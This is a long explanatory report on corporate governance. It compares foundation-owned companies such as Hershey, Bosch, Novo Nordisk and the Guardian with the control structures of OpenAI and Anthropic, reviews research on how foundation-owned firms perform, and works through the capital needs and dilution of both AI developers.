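# Limits of foundation-owned companies as a precedent for frontier AI developers

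## Which foundation-owned companies are AI developers compared with, and how are the developers built?

A foundation-owned company is a business whose controlling votes belong to a foundation or trust that has no owners of its own. The best-known examples include Hershey, which makes chocolate; Bosch, which makes car parts and power tools; Novo Nordisk, which makes insulin and weight-loss drugs; and the Guardian, a newspaper. Writers on corporate governance have begun to compare these companies with OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the handful of firms, called frontier AI developers, that train the most capable AI models. Both OpenAI and Anthropic have placed a body with a public mission above a business that sells to customers and takes money from investors.

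The comparison is appealing because OpenAI's and Anthropic's arrangements don't have much of a record. OpenAI's present structure dates from October 2025 and Anthropic joined the stock market only in November 2026, whereas a charitable trust has controlled Hershey for more than a century. In *From Chocolate to ChatGPT*, an essay for the philanthropy-history site HistPhil, the anthropologist Peter Kurie calls Hershey a clear precedent for OpenAI. In *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, the Harvard legal scholars Fried and Reiter (2026) argue that the old companies never faced the conflict that OpenAI and Anthropic have built into their own structures. Much of this disagreement is about who holds which rights over a company.

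### How a body without owners can control a company

A foundation is a legal entity that holds assets, permanently given away by its founder, for a purpose written into its charter. It has no shareholders, so nobody can sell it or draw a dividend from it, and its board usually chooses its own successors. A trust has much the same effect through a different legal structure. Its trustees hold property in their own names but may use it only for the people or purpose the founder named. When either controls a business, scholars call it an enterprise foundation or an industrial foundation.

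Nobody can buy out a foundation against its will, so foundation ownership suits a founder who wants a company to keep its character for generations. But no shareholder can vote out the foundation's board. Fried and Reiter use "guardians" for self-appointed people who may put a firm's mission above its investors' interests, and call them "agents without principals". Any outside check comes mostly from the state. In the United States that usually means a state attorney general, who can sue a charity's board if it strays from the charity's purpose.

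Ordinary shares carry equal proportions of control rights (the power to elect directors and block decisions) and cash-flow rights (the claim to dividends and to the proceeds of a sale). A company's charter can separate the two, which is how a foundation can keep control while outside investors (holders who bought their stock for a financial return) own most of the business.

A foundation can control a company with a minority of its equity, usually by holding a class of stock with extra votes. If a foundation owns a fraction *e* of the shares, and its shares carry *k* votes each while all others carry one, it has *ke* / (*ke* + 1 − *e*) of the votes. Hershey's special class carries ten votes a share, so a holder of 28% of the equity, all of it in that class, has 2.8 / (2.8 + 0.72) of the votes, or about 80%. A charter can also separate voting rights from equity almost entirely, as Bosch's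 does, or give one holder the right to appoint directors regardless of how much stock that holder owns. OpenAI and Anthropic both rely on such appointment rights.

### Four precedents

Milton Hershey put his chocolate company into a charitable trust in 1918 to support the school that he and his wife had founded for orphan boys. The company sold shares to the public in 1927, but the trust kept control. Kurie puts the trust's present holding at roughly 80% of the votes and about 28% of the equity, and its total assets at around $23 billion. The trust's income pays for the Milton Hershey School, a free boarding school for children from low-income families. Successive trustees have chosen to keep the company, though Milton Hershey did not require the trust to do so.

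The Robert Bosch Stiftung, a charitable foundation, owns about 94% of Bosch's equity but has no votes. A separate industrial trust, the Robert Bosch Industrietreuhand, holds about 93% of the votes and almost no equity, and acts as the owner in business matters. The founder's family holds most of the remaining equity and votes. The foundation spends its dividends on health, education and similar causes, while the trust looks after the company and is meant to keep it independent.

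The Novo Nordisk Foundation, in Denmark, owns about 28% of Novo Nordisk's equity through a subsidiary, Novo Holdings. It has about 77% of the votes, again through stock with ten times the usual voting power. Under its charter, it exists both to provide a stable basis for the companies it controls and to support science and humanitarian work. Sales of the weight-loss drugs Ozempic and Wegovy have made it, by Kurie's account, the wealthiest philanthropy in the world.

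The Guardian's owner, the Scott Trust, dates from 1936, when the Scott family gave up its ownership of the paper. Since 2008 the trust has been a limited company that may not pay dividends. It owns all of Guardian Media Group, and its purpose is to secure the paper's financial and editorial independence permanently. Unlike at Hershey, where the company funds its owner, the trust has an endowment of more than £1 billion that helps cover the paper's losses.

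| Company | Holder of the controlling votes | Votes | Equity | Purpose of the controlling body | Outside investors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hershey | Hershey Trust | about 80% | about 28% | Pay for a school for children from low-income families | Yes |
| Bosch | Robert Bosch Industrietreuhand | about 93% | almost none; a charitable foundation has about 94%, without votes | Look after the business and keep it independent | No |
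| Novo Nordisk | Novo Nordisk Foundation, through Novo Holdings | about 77% | about 28% | Give the companies a stable basis; fund science and humanitarian work | Yes |
| The Guardian | Scott Trust | 100% | 100% | Keep the paper independent | No |

Only Hershey and Novo Nordisk have many outside investors, so they are the two relevant cases for how a mission can coexist with a stock market listing. Bosch and the Guardian show how a purpose can last when no outside investors expect a return.

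### OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit laboratory. Its mission was, and still is, to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly a system that can do most economically valuable work as well as people can) benefits all of humanity. Building advanced systems soon cost more than a charity could raise, so in 2019 the nonprofit set up a for-profit subsidiary that could take investors' money. OpenAI capped these investors' returns. First-round investors could receive up to 100 times what they put in, so a $10 million investment could return at most $1 billion. Anything above the caps belonged to the nonprofit.

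Under OpenAI's capped-profit arrangement, the nonprofit had management control, the right to all profits above the caps, and only about 2% of the equity, according to *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) by Not For Private Gain, a group that had campaigned against the company's plans. Microsoft had invested more than $13 billion and reportedly had a claim to roughly 49% of the profits, a figure from The Decoder's *OpenAI restructures under new foundation*. The nonprofit therefore controlled the company but would receive very little of the money unless profits exceeded the caps.

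In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to end its nonprofit's control of the business. A new company would run the business, and the nonprofit would become a minority shareholder and fund grants in health care, education and science. Press reports put the nonprofit's likely stake at about $30 billion, or between 9% and 19% of the company depending on the valuation used. The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who oversee the nonprofit, negotiated with OpenAI for nearly a year and agreed not to object only after winning 20 concessions.

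The result took effect on 28 October 2025. The nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation, and the business became OpenAI Group, a public benefit corporation (PBC). A PBC is a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' returns, the interests of the people whom the company affects, and a stated public benefit. On its own that is a weak constraint, since in practice only shareholders can enforce it. OpenAI's *Our structure* lists who owned OpenAI Group when the deal closed:

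- the OpenAI Foundation, 26%, worth about $130 billion, plus a warrant (a right to receive more shares later);
- Microsoft, roughly 27%;
- current and former employees and other investors, the remaining 47%.

The caps are gone, and all holders now own the same type of stock and gain in proportion as its value rises. Under the old rules, the nonprofit would have received all returns beyond a certain point. Now it receives about a quarter of all gains, and more if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years, which is when the warrant pays. A 26% stake worth $130 billion implies a company worth $500 billion, so the threshold is the share price that would have valued OpenAI Group at $5 trillion on the day of the deal. Not For Private Gain objects to the incentive this creates, because it rewards the Foundation for speed in cases where caution might be better for the public.

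The Foundation has more control over OpenAI Group than a 26% stake would normally give it. It holds special stock, called Class N, that lets it appoint every director and replace any of them at any time. Major changes to the structure also require its approval. On safety and security questions, the directors must consider only the mission, and a Foundation committee can halt the release of a model. On other questions, the directors balance the mission against returns, as at any PBC.

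Two features weaken this. The first is that shareholders can also dismiss directors by a two-thirds vote, though holders other than the Foundation may not remove more than a third of the board in any twelve months. If the Foundation had opposed a removal with its 26%, the other holders would have needed about nine-tenths of the remaining stock, and the Foundation would still have chosen the replacements, so the threat looks modest for now. The second and more serious feature is the overlap between the boards. When the deal closed, seven of the Foundation's eight directors also sat on OpenAI Group's board, though one of the seven was due to step back from it within a year. The power to discipline the Group's directors is a weaker check when most of the people who hold it are those same directors.

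The percentages have since changed. Infobae's *Microsoft recibió USD 10.000 millones de OpenAI en un trimestre* (2026), citing the news site TechCrunch, puts Microsoft's stake in OpenAI at 25% in June 2026 and 24% in September. The Japanese investor SoftBank had reached about 13% by the start of October, according to TNOnline's *SoftBank investe mais US$ 10 bilhões na OpenAI*. In November OpenAI raised another $11 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. *OpenAI gets $11 billion funding at $1.25 trillion valuation, source says* (2026) describes this as the first part of a larger round. The $11 billion alone would dilute existing holdings by just under 1%.

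OpenAI gives the Foundation's own share only as of the closing. If that share has shrunk at the same rate as Microsoft's, it was about 23% in September 2026, but this is an estimate, and Microsoft has not explained why its stake fell. Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026) quotes a New York Times report on a tax filing the newspaper obtained. According to the filing, the Foundation held $140.2 billion in equity and $26.8 billion in rights to further shares, presumably the warrant, at the end of 2025. It had started that year with about $14 million on hand.

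Anthropic, founded by seven people in 2021, is also a PBC, but it has no charity as a large shareholder. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which is meant to have five independent trustees and has no financial stake in the company, elects and removes a majority of the directors. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* reports from the prospectus that the co-founders together hold 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters. A large enough majority of stockholders can change or end the trust arrangement without the trustees' consent. The shares began trading on Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. Nairametrics' *Anthropic IPO proceeds hit $93.5 billion as underwriters exercise extra share option* (2026) puts the public offering at $93.5 billion and a private sale to seven technology companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, at about $26 billion more. Bosch is the most similar of the four older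 companies, because its votes also belong to a trust with almost no equity. But Bosch's trust has 93% of the votes on all matters and answers to no outside investors.

### What the comparison claims

Kurie grew up in Hershey, Pennsylvania, home of one of the precedents. He returned as a graduate student to study the trust's place in the life of the town and published a book about it, *In Chocolate We Trust*, in 2018. He argues first that the cases are alike in structure, because in each a single charitable organisation controls a very large business while owning only about a quarter of it. He considers OpenAI closest to the industrial foundations of Northern Europe, such as Novo Nordisk's. American examples are scarce because the Tax Reform Act of 1969 imposed steep penalties on private foundations with controlling stakes in businesses. Hershey escaped them because it was an older charitable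 trust. He thinks Patagonia and Anthropic go less far than OpenAI because neither gives one charity direct control.

The second half of Kurie's argument concerns legitimacy, and his main example is a failed sale. In 2002 the Hershey Trust's leaders voted to sell the controlling stake because they worried that the school depended too heavily on one company. Townspeople and employees thought a small group was serving its own interests. Their campaign brought in Pennsylvania's attorney general, a court halted the sale, and several trustees resigned. Kurie compares this with the OpenAI board's attempt to dismiss its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023. Although Hershey's trustees were trying to give up control and OpenAI's directors were trying to assert it, both groups said they were acting for the public good, both faced a revolt, and in both cases the state ended up mediating who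 was in charge.

He therefore treats Hershey as only a limited precedent. He thinks charitable control can turn corporate power to public ends, but only under relentless outside scrutiny. He counts it as an advantage of OpenAI's structure that charity law lets an attorney general step in when the Foundation drifts from its mission, which no law allows at an ordinary company. He also worries that OpenAI's boards overlap almost completely and that its mission is so broad it could justify nearly any decision, problems that Hershey lacked or had in milder form. Hershey's trust exists to run a school, so it can at least check whether it is doing that.

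He is imprecise when he writes that the Foundation's control lasts only as long as its leaders choose to keep it, as at Hershey. OpenAI must give the two attorneys general 21 days' notice of any transaction that narrows the Foundation's rights, and Pennsylvania changed its rules after 2002 so that its attorney general reviews any sale of the Hershey stake. Neither board can therefore give up control without state officials knowing. If anything, this supports his larger argument, which relies on the state as the check.

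Fried and Reiter criticize the comparison by considering whether each older company's mission could cost investors money. Bosch has no investors who could lose money. Hershey and Novo Nordisk have many, but Fried and Reiter describe the missions of their controlling bodies as "highly aligned with investor interests". A school funded by Hershey's dividends, for example, wants much the same from the company as a pension fund does. At OpenAI and Anthropic, the mission may require the company to hold back a profitable model at the investors' expense.

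Fried and Reiter know of only one earlier firm with a conflict that sharp, the ice-cream maker Ben & Jerry's. When the consumer-goods group Unilever bought it in 2000, Unilever agreed to leave a self-perpetuating board in place with power to defend the brand's social mission. For about two decades the two sides settled their differences in private. In 2021 the board announced, against Unilever's wishes, that it would not renew the licence of the company's Israeli partner. Boycotts and lawsuits followed, and Unilever lost billions of dollars in market value. Unilever then gave the Israeli licensee the right to keep selling the ice cream permanently, so the directors brought about the outcome they had tried to prevent. Fried and Reiter interpret OpenAI's 2023 crisis in the same way.

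Two episodes are little evidence for a general rule, and Fried and Reiter admit that guardians might work well at other firms, even indefinitely. Fried also discloses that he was an expert witness in a confidential arbitration connected to one of the disputes he describes. The distinction they draw among the older companies is stronger, because Kurie's own evidence supports it. By his account, the Hershey Trust paid for a school, built up a town and kept jobs local while the company's profits grew. He gives no case in which the trustees made Hershey give up a large profit to benefit people outside the firm. When such a conflict arose in 2002, the trustees supported the sale and the state protected the town.

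The Guardian is the closest example of a real sacrifice, because the Scott Trust spends its own money to keep running a newspaper that an ordinary owner might have cut back or sold. The trust can do this because it owns the whole company. Nobody has yet shown that any foundation regularly asks outside shareholders to make the same sacrifice.

### Five points of comparison

A precedent can differ from a new case in many ways that do not matter, but five features of frontier AI developers affect whether a foundation's control would hold, or would be worth having if it did.

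One difference is the need for capital. Anthropic raised about $117.6 billion in one week of November 2026, excluding money that went to selling shareholders, and none of the four older companies has ever had to sell nearly that much new stock. Another difference is the power of employees. OpenAI's employees own part of the company and have skills that any rival would pay for, and nearly all of them threatened to leave in 2023. Workers at a chocolate factory can campaign against their trustees, but they could hardly move the business to a rival by leaving.

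Other investors are strategic partners that also sell computing power to the developer or hold rights to its technology, so they have interests that the stock price does not capture. Microsoft, for example, owned about a quarter of OpenAI Group in the three months to September 2026. According to Infobae, it booked $10 billion of revenue from its dealings with OpenAI in that period, nearly 11% of its total revenue.

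Fourth, the check Kurie relies on works slowly, through petitions, hearings and court orders, and it is unclear what an attorney general can do about a boardroom crisis that ends within a week.

The last difference is how many people could be harmed. The Hershey Trust is responsible for the pupils of one school and, as became clear in 2002, for a town of about 14,000 people. Anthropic has warned that AI could one day kill as many as 8 billion people, according to *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report published in The Standard. Most of them will never own a share in an AI company or live in a state whose attorney general oversees one.

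## What do studies find about companies owned by foundations?

Agency theory, a standard theory of corporate governance, implies that foundation ownership should work badly. The managers of a large company usually don't own it. They can buy other companies to make themselves more important, or keep a failing division open because closing it would be unpleasant, and the owners bear most of the cost. This gives the owners a reason to watch the managers. If they fail to, an outsider can buy the company cheaply, replace the managers and profit from the improvement.

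A foundation weakens both kinds of discipline, because nobody on its board can personally take the company's profits and no bidder can buy control without the board's consent. Hansmann and Thomsen (2018) report in *The Governance of Foundation-Owned Firms* that Danish foundation directors receive a fixed fee and no stock options, and that their average age is 64, so few of them are working towards a better job. They add that the Danish regulator can remove directors for gross violations of the law or the foundation's charter, but not for poor profits. Simple agency theory therefore predicts that foundation-owned companies will do worse than their rivals.

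The opposing argument is that people can more easily trust an owner who gains nothing by breaking a promise. Henry Hansmann, a law professor at Yale, made a version of this argument in 1980 about customers who cannot judge what they buy. A for-profit nursing home can gain by cutting care that relatives never see, whereas the managers of a nonprofit home cannot keep the savings. Schröder and Thomsen (2025), in *Foundation Ownership and Financial Performance*, extend the argument to employees and others who deal with a company for years. A technician may spend a decade learning machines that only one company uses, and a new owner could then cut her pay or sell the division. Her risk is smaller if the owner is a foundation that never intends to sell.

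This is the best theoretical reason to take the precedents seriously for AI developers, since neither customers nor the public can easily check how safe a model is. But the argument depends on directors who care about the foundation's purpose and are good at their jobs, and foundation ownership doesn't reward competence, although it does remove the reward for cheating.

### Profits, growth and survival

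Steen Thomsen, of Copenhagen Business School, has written or co-written much of the research on whether these companies underperform. His *Foundation Ownership and Firm Performance* (2018) reviews the results country by country. The best evidence comes from Denmark, where foundation-owned companies account for about 5% of employment but half of research and development and 70% of the stock market's value.

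In an early study, Steen Thomsen compared foundation-owned companies with investor-owned and family-owned ones among the 300 largest non-financial companies in Denmark between 1982 and 1992. He found no significant difference in return on equity, return on assets or sales growth. The foundation-owned companies had steadier earnings and relied less on debt. His later study with Caspar Rose covered 171 companies on the Copenhagen stock exchange from 1996 to 1999. Foundations had majority control of 20 of them, and those 20 did as well as the rest on profitability, market value and risk-adjusted stock returns.

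The results are less favorable when they include small companies. Christa Børsting, Thomsen and two colleagues studied all Danish foundation-owned companies from 2000 to 2012, including unlisted ones that earlier work had left out. On average, these companies earned a lower return on their assets than other companies, and their sales grew by 4.8% a year, against 6.7%. Over twelve years, those rates would multiply sales by about 1.8 and 2.2 respectively. Thomsen suggests that foundation-owned companies grow more slowly partly because foundations avoid acquisitions that would dilute their control or require heavy borrowing.

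In that study, large foundation-owned companies earned more on their assets than other large companies, but small ones earned less than other small companies. Thomsen also cites work in which research spending improved results at foundation-owned companies but not at others. Both findings support using these companies as a precedent, because OpenAI and Anthropic are large and spend heavily on research.

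German studies, several of them by researchers who do not work with Thomsen, are less favorable to foundation ownership. Draheim and Franke matched foundation-owned companies in Germany with others of similar size in the same industry. The foundation-owned companies had a slightly but not significantly lower return on assets, and a significantly lower return on equity. Thomsen thinks these companies may employ more people than they need and borrow less than they could. Another German study examined share prices after 52 announcements that a foundation was changing its stake. Prices rose after the 22 reductions and did not fall significantly after the 30 increases. Investors seem to have liked foundations reducing their stakes, which counts against the view that outside shareholders value a foundation's presence.

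Thomsen also reports that foundation-owned companies survive longer and replace their managers less often, citing an earlier version of Thomsen, Poulsen and colleagues' *Industrial Foundations as Long-Term Owners* (2018). Most founders wanted longer survival, but it is weaker evidence of good management, because a company whose owner refuses every takeover bid will usually outlast one whose owners accept a good price.

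### The widest comparison

Schröder and Thomsen's 2025 paper extends the evidence beyond Northern Europe. They studied 296 listed companies from more than 40 countries, 97 of them foundation-owned, using 4,466 yearly observations from 2001 to 2020. A company counted as foundation-owned if a foundation was its largest owner and held at least 20% of the votes. They compared the foundation-owned companies with family-owned and investor-owned ones of similar size in the same industries.

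They used two main measures of performance. Return on assets is a year's operating earnings, before depreciation, as a percentage of everything the company owns. Tobin's q is the company's stock-market value plus its debt, divided by the recorded value of its assets. A higher q means investors expect more from the business.

| Measure | Foundation-owned | Comparison companies |
|---|---|---|
| Return on assets, mean | 12.1% | 10.0% |
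| Return on assets, median | 11.7% | 10.3% |
| Tobin's q, mean | 1.63 | 1.32 |
| Tobin's q, median | 1.07 | 0.95 |
| Annual sales growth, mean | 7.6% | 7.1% |
| Debt as a share of assets, mean | 21.5% | 22.8% |
| Age of company, mean | 68 years | 51 years |

After adjusting for size, debt, age, industry and other factors, Schröder and Thomsen estimate that foundation-owned companies' return on assets was about 2.8 percentage points higher than their rivals', and their Tobin's q 0.54 higher. The foundation-owned companies in this sample grew no more slowly than their rivals and borrowed only slightly less, so the Danish pattern of slow growth may not hold among listed companies elsewhere.

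The advantage in market value varies widely among companies. It was about 1.4 in medicine and medical equipment, compared with about 0.4 in other industries. Schröder and Thomsen estimated it at different points in the range of valuations and found that it was only 0.07 at the 25th percentile and 0.14 at the 75th. A few very highly valued companies, presumably including Novo Nordisk, must account for much of the average. The advantage in profitability is more even, at around 1.5 percentage points across the range.

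Agency theory predicts that managers with weak owners will overpay for other companies, so acquisitions test it more directly. Over the seven days around an announcement, foundation-owned buyers' shares beat the market by 1.2% on average, compared with 0.93% for other buyers. Over eleven days, the figures were 1.4% and 0.7%. Schröder and Thomsen think foundations go ahead only with clearly good deals because paying with new stock dilutes their control and paying with cash uses up reserves.

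In the same research, the market value of foundation-owned companies recovered more strongly after the 2008 financial crisis than that of matched companies. The foundation-owned companies also seem to have kept more of their staff, as we would expect from the theory about promises, but that estimate rests on 197 observations and is barely statistically significant.

The effect of outside shareholders on foundation-owned companies is less clear. Schröder and Thomsen found that listed foundation-owned companies earned about 3.4 percentage points less on their assets than comparable unlisted ones, and invested less. They suspect that pressure for short-term earnings is the cause. An earlier study in Thomsen's review, of Danish and Swedish companies from 2003 to 2009, found that listed foundation-owned companies did better than similar listed companies, while unlisted ones did worse. Both findings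 could be right because the studies use different comparison groups, but together they give little guidance to a company such as Anthropic that has just gone public.

Several foundations that own companies, including the Carlsberg and Novo Nordisk foundations, helped pay for Schröder and Thomsen's research. The researchers disclose this funding and do not claim that foundation ownership causes better performance. Still, because such foundations helped fund the most favourable international result, an independent team should try to reproduce it.

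### Distance between the two boards

In *Managerial Distance and Virtual Ownership* (2013), Hansmann and Thomsen asked why some foundations are better owners than others. They compared 113 foundation-owned Danish companies with one another, using data from 2003 to 2008. Comparing them with ordinary companies was difficult because in several industries the foundation-owned companies were much larger than any investor-owned rival in Denmark.

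They built a composite score, called managerial distance, that measures how separate the foundation's identity is from the company's. A foundation scores higher if its board does not overlap with the company's board, if outsiders own part of the company, if the company's shares trade on an exchange, or if the foundation has charitable aims of its own. The 2018 version of the study covers 110 companies and renames the score the Foundation Governance Index. It appeared in the *Journal of Legal Analysis* in 2021. In both versions, companies whose foundations scored higher performed better, and the result held up under a range of statistical checks.

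Hansmann and Thomsen offer two explanations. One is that managers find it harder to win over a separate board. A director who helped to plan a factory may defend it long after it starts losing money, while a director who sees only the foundation's accounts is more likely to ask why it is still open. The other is that separate directors see themselves as representing the founder, who wanted the company to succeed. Hansmann and Thomsen cannot distinguish between the two with their data, though they think only the second explains how foundations without any profit motive can match ordinary investors.

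OpenAI would score poorly because its two boards overlap. Anthropic's trust, whose trustees are meant to be independent, looks closer to the arrangement that worked in Denmark. But the score measures how strongly a foundation's directors are led to focus on the company's profits, and Hansmann and Thomsen call such directors "virtual owners" because they see decisions much as a profit-seeking owner would. Their result is a good argument for separate boards as a way to run a business well, but it gives no reason to think that a separate board would hold back a profitable AI model.

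### Which companies the samples leave out

The legal scholars Eldar and Ørberg point out in *The Anatomy of Nonprofit Control of Business Enterprise* that many foundation-owned companies are consumer brands with long reputations, such as Rolex, Ikea and Carlsberg. Others, such as Novo Nordisk and Lundbeck, sell essential medicines under patent. These businesses bring in steady cash even in bad years, which suits a foundation that has grants to pay and may receive fewer donations in a recession. They can also fund much of their growth from profits. Eldar and Ørberg distinguish them from companies that a nonprofit controls to make the business itself serve a social purpose, as OpenAI's nonprofit originally did.

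The usual worry about the evidence is that founders give foundations their best companies. Few people would set up a perpetual trust for a failing business, so a foundation-owned company may be profitable because it was already profitable before the foundation owned it. Hansmann and Thomsen reply that foundations had owned the companies in their Danish sample for about four decades on average, and Schröder and Thomsen give an average of 44 years for theirs. An early lead in profits normally fades within a few years, so it could hardly explain good results four decades later.

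That is a fair answer about early profits, but it does not address the type of business. A brewery that could finance itself in 1900 may still be able to today. If founders mostly chose foundation ownership for companies that needed little outside money, that difference would last as long as the companies stayed in the same trade. The studies adjust for industry and size but not for how much new equity a company would have needed.

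Limited capital can even make a company look better than it is, as Hansmann and Thomsen acknowledge. Suppose three projects cost $100 million each and return 20%, 15% and 10% a year, while capital costs 8%. A company that can afford only the first two earns an average of 17.5%. A rival that funds all three earns 15% and appears less efficient, yet it makes $2 million a year more after paying for its capital. A foundation-owned company may therefore have a high return on assets because it is well run, or because it turned down worthwhile investments to protect the foundation's control.

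Companies also drop out of the data over time. Hansmann and Thomsen note that foreign buyers often take over the most profitable ordinary companies in Denmark, which then leave the stock exchange and the comparison group. Foundations usually refuse such offers, so their successful companies stay in the data. But a list of today's foundation-owned companies would also leave some out. The Wellcome Trust, a British charity, once controlled a drug company that developed the first treatment for HIV. Eldar and Ørberg say that the trust sold the company because of heavy competition, and that it merged with Glaxo. The trust now funds research without controlling a drug maker, so the list would omit its former company. It would also omit any company that sold so much new stock that its foundation lost control.

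Schröder and Thomsen also left out banks, because regulation affects their profits, and foundations with links to government, because a political owner may have other aims. These are good reasons, but the exclusions remove one of the worst examples of foundation ownership, Italian banks. Charitable foundations control many of these banks, and local politicians dominate many of the foundations' boards. Thomsen's review cites findings that these banks had more bad loans and less capital than others.

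One of Schröder and Thomsen's tests, which divided foundation-owned companies by how long ago the foundation had taken over, fits this concern. Companies taken over more than 45 years ago were clearly more profitable than their rivals, but for more recent takeovers the difference in return on assets was not significant. Schröder and Thomsen take this as evidence against the idea that founders simply chose strong companies for foundation ownership, because such an advantage should shrink with age. But the same pattern would appear if weaker foundation-owned companies had been sold or had failed, leaving mainly strong ones among the oldest.

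The cleanest test is to follow companies as they change owners. In a study described in Thomsen's review, Johan Kuhn and Thomsen compared companies that moved into foundation ownership with similar ones that did not, and found no significant effect on performance. This counts against both agency theory, which implies that performance should worsen after the change, and the claim that foundations make companies more profitable.

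The evidence suggests that foundation ownership does not usually ruin an established company that can fund itself, and at large listed companies it often goes along with good results. Very little of the evidence concerns young companies. The foundation-owned companies in Schröder and Thomsen's sample were 68 years old on average. In another international study, of 411 listed companies, the youngest foundation-controlled one was the Swedish housebuilder Bonava, which dates from 2013 (CLS Blue Sky Blog, *How Foundation Ownership Affects Creditor Governance*, 2024) and is older than Anthropic.

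Adjusting for age cannot fill that gap because the samples contain so few companies that are both young and dependent on new investors. Thomsen expects patient ownership to help large firms more than small start-ups, and he thinks a foundation's reluctance to dilute its stake matters less when a company already has plenty of capital. Size goes with good results in these studies, and OpenAI and Anthropic are large, but they also need outside money on a scale that the older companies avoided. The studies measure how companies perform while a foundation remains in control, not how likely a foundation is to keep control of a company that sells new stock every few months.

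## Can a foundation stay in control of a company that must raise hundreds of billions?

A growing company can pay for new factories or data centres from profits, by borrowing, or by selling new shares. Selling new shares reduces the foundation's percentage of the company unless the foundation buys enough of them to keep its percentage the same. The older foundation-owned companies have rarely sold new shares on a large scale.

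### How the older companies pay for growth

Novo Nordisk has recently grown very fast, so it is the hardest test among the four precedents. In 2024 its operations generated about 121 billion Danish kroner ($17.5 billion) in cash. It spent about 47 billion kroner ($7 billion) on factories and equipment, nearly twice as much as the year before, and another $11 billion on three plants that had belonged to the drug manufacturer Catalent. Those purchases made its free cash flow negative for the year, and it borrowed to help cover them, but it sold no new stock. Its owner, the foundation's investment company Novo Holdings, also helped by buying all of Catalent for $16.5 billion and selling the three plants to Novo Nordisk.

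Hershey needs much less capital. Its operations produced about $2.5 billion of cash in 2024, and it spent only about a quarter of that on plants and equipment. It paid more than $1 billion in dividends, some of it to the trust.

Bosch spent nearly €8 billion on research and about €5 billion on plants and equipment in 2024, and still made an operating profit of about €3 billion. Its dividends are small, so most of the profit stays in the business. In 2025 it paid about $8 billion for a heating and cooling business, the largest purchase in its history, without selling stock to outside investors.

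The Guardian's parent group used about £37 million of cash in the year to March 2024, roughly 3% of the Scott Trust's endowment of about £1.3 billion. A well-invested fund can sustain withdrawals at that rate more or less indefinitely.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic have to pay for

OpenAI spent $34 billion in 2025, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Financials Leaked Ahead Of IPO*, which summarises audited figures that the Financial Times obtained. Its net loss was about $39 billion, but some $30 billion of that was a non-cash accounting charge tied to the rising value of investors' rights under the old structure. Without restructuring charges and other non-cash items, the loss was $8 billion.

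OpenAI's losses have since grown. In the third quarter of 2026, it had revenue of about $10 billion and an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion, which excludes $2.6 billion of stock paid to employees (Interfax-Ukraine, *OpenAI провела інвестраунд на $15 млрд, отримавши оцінку в $1,25 трлн*). It has also committed to spending more than $1.4 trillion on infrastructure over an unspecified number of years (Bloomberg in The Straits Times, *OpenAI valued at $1 trillion after record $157 billion funding round*; the headline figures are in Singapore dollars).

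Anthropic's accounts contain a similar distortion. It lost $104 billion in the first nine months of 2026 on revenue of $33.2 billion, but Anews' *Anthropic shares rise over 30% in market debut* (2026) attributes $94.3 billion of the loss to financing agreements, mainly convertible notes. The notes are loans that can turn into stock, so they became more valuable as Anthropic did. The remaining loss was just under $10 billion.

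The larger burden is what Anthropic has promised to spend on computing power. Press figures range from $417 billion to more than $900 billion, mostly because reporters counted different things and used different versions of its prospectus, part of the S-1 form a company files with American regulators before selling stock to the public. *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses* (Hoffman, Gold and Goswami, 2026), a report on the October filing, gives the lowest figure. CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals* gives a higher one, which Reuters took from a confidential draft. UA.News' *Anthropic commits up to $567 billion for computing capacity* repeats a figure from Fortune, and Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* adds up the individual contracts. Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic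 Begins IPO Journey* (2026) gives the most complete total, from the amended filing of 10 November.

| Reported total | What it counts |
|---|---|
| $417 billion | Future leases of computing power and infrastructure |
| At least $518 billion | Expected spending with six partners over about a decade |
| $542–567 billion | The $417 billion, plus capacity reserved for 2028–2031 |
| About $800 billion | Journalists' sums of separate contracts, firm and optional |
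| $900.9 billion | Purchase commitments and leases together, running to 2045 |

The $518 billion Anthropic expected to spend consisted of at least $111.1 billion with Google, $110 billion with Amazon, $31.4 billion with Microsoft, $161.2 billion on leases of equipment linked to the chip designer Broadcom, up to $84.5 billion with Elon Musk's xAI, and more than $20 billion on capacity from the chipmaker AMD. The Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Broadcom-linked commitments come to about $414 billion, or 80% of the total, and Anthropic must pay nearly all of that whether or not it uses the computing power. It could cancel most of the xAI deal with 90 days' notice.

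IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* explains that journalists had to calculate the total themselves in October because Anthropic had redacted it from its public filing. The November figure is larger partly because Anthropic kept signing contracts. UA.News puts its deals with SpaceX, which now includes xAI, at up to $120.5 billion. The November figure is the best available because it comes from Anthropic and covers both purchases and leases, but it leaves out some obligations. Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* reports another $150–175 billion of arrangements without fixed dollar amounts.

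Anthropic has to pay $70.7 billion in the year to September 2027, about ten times what Novo Nordisk spent on factories and equipment in 2024. About half of the $900.9 billion total falls due by the end of 2030.

### How much of OpenAI the Foundation still owns

When a company sells new stock, existing holders who buy none of it end up with a smaller percentage of a company that now has more money. This is dilution, and the arithmetic is simple. Investors who put in $10 billion and leave the company worth $100 billion own 10% of it. The earlier holders share the other 90% in their old proportions, so each of them keeps nine-tenths of its former percentage:

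new share = old share × (1 − money raised ÷ value after the round)

OpenAI has held two funding rounds since its restructuring in October 2025, when the OpenAI Foundation held a 26% stake. In March 2026 it closed a $122 billion round that left it worth $852 billion. The Foundation's stake would therefore fall to 26% × (1 − 122 ÷ 852), or 22.3%. The second round began in November at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* describes this as the value before the new money. The round had raised $15 billion by mid-November, according to Interfax-Ukraine.

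Amazon promised $50 billion of the March round but paid only $15 billion at first, and the other $35 billion depends on conditions that OpenAI may not have met. The table therefore gives the Foundation's share with and without the $35 billion, assuming the Foundation has neither bought nor sold stock.

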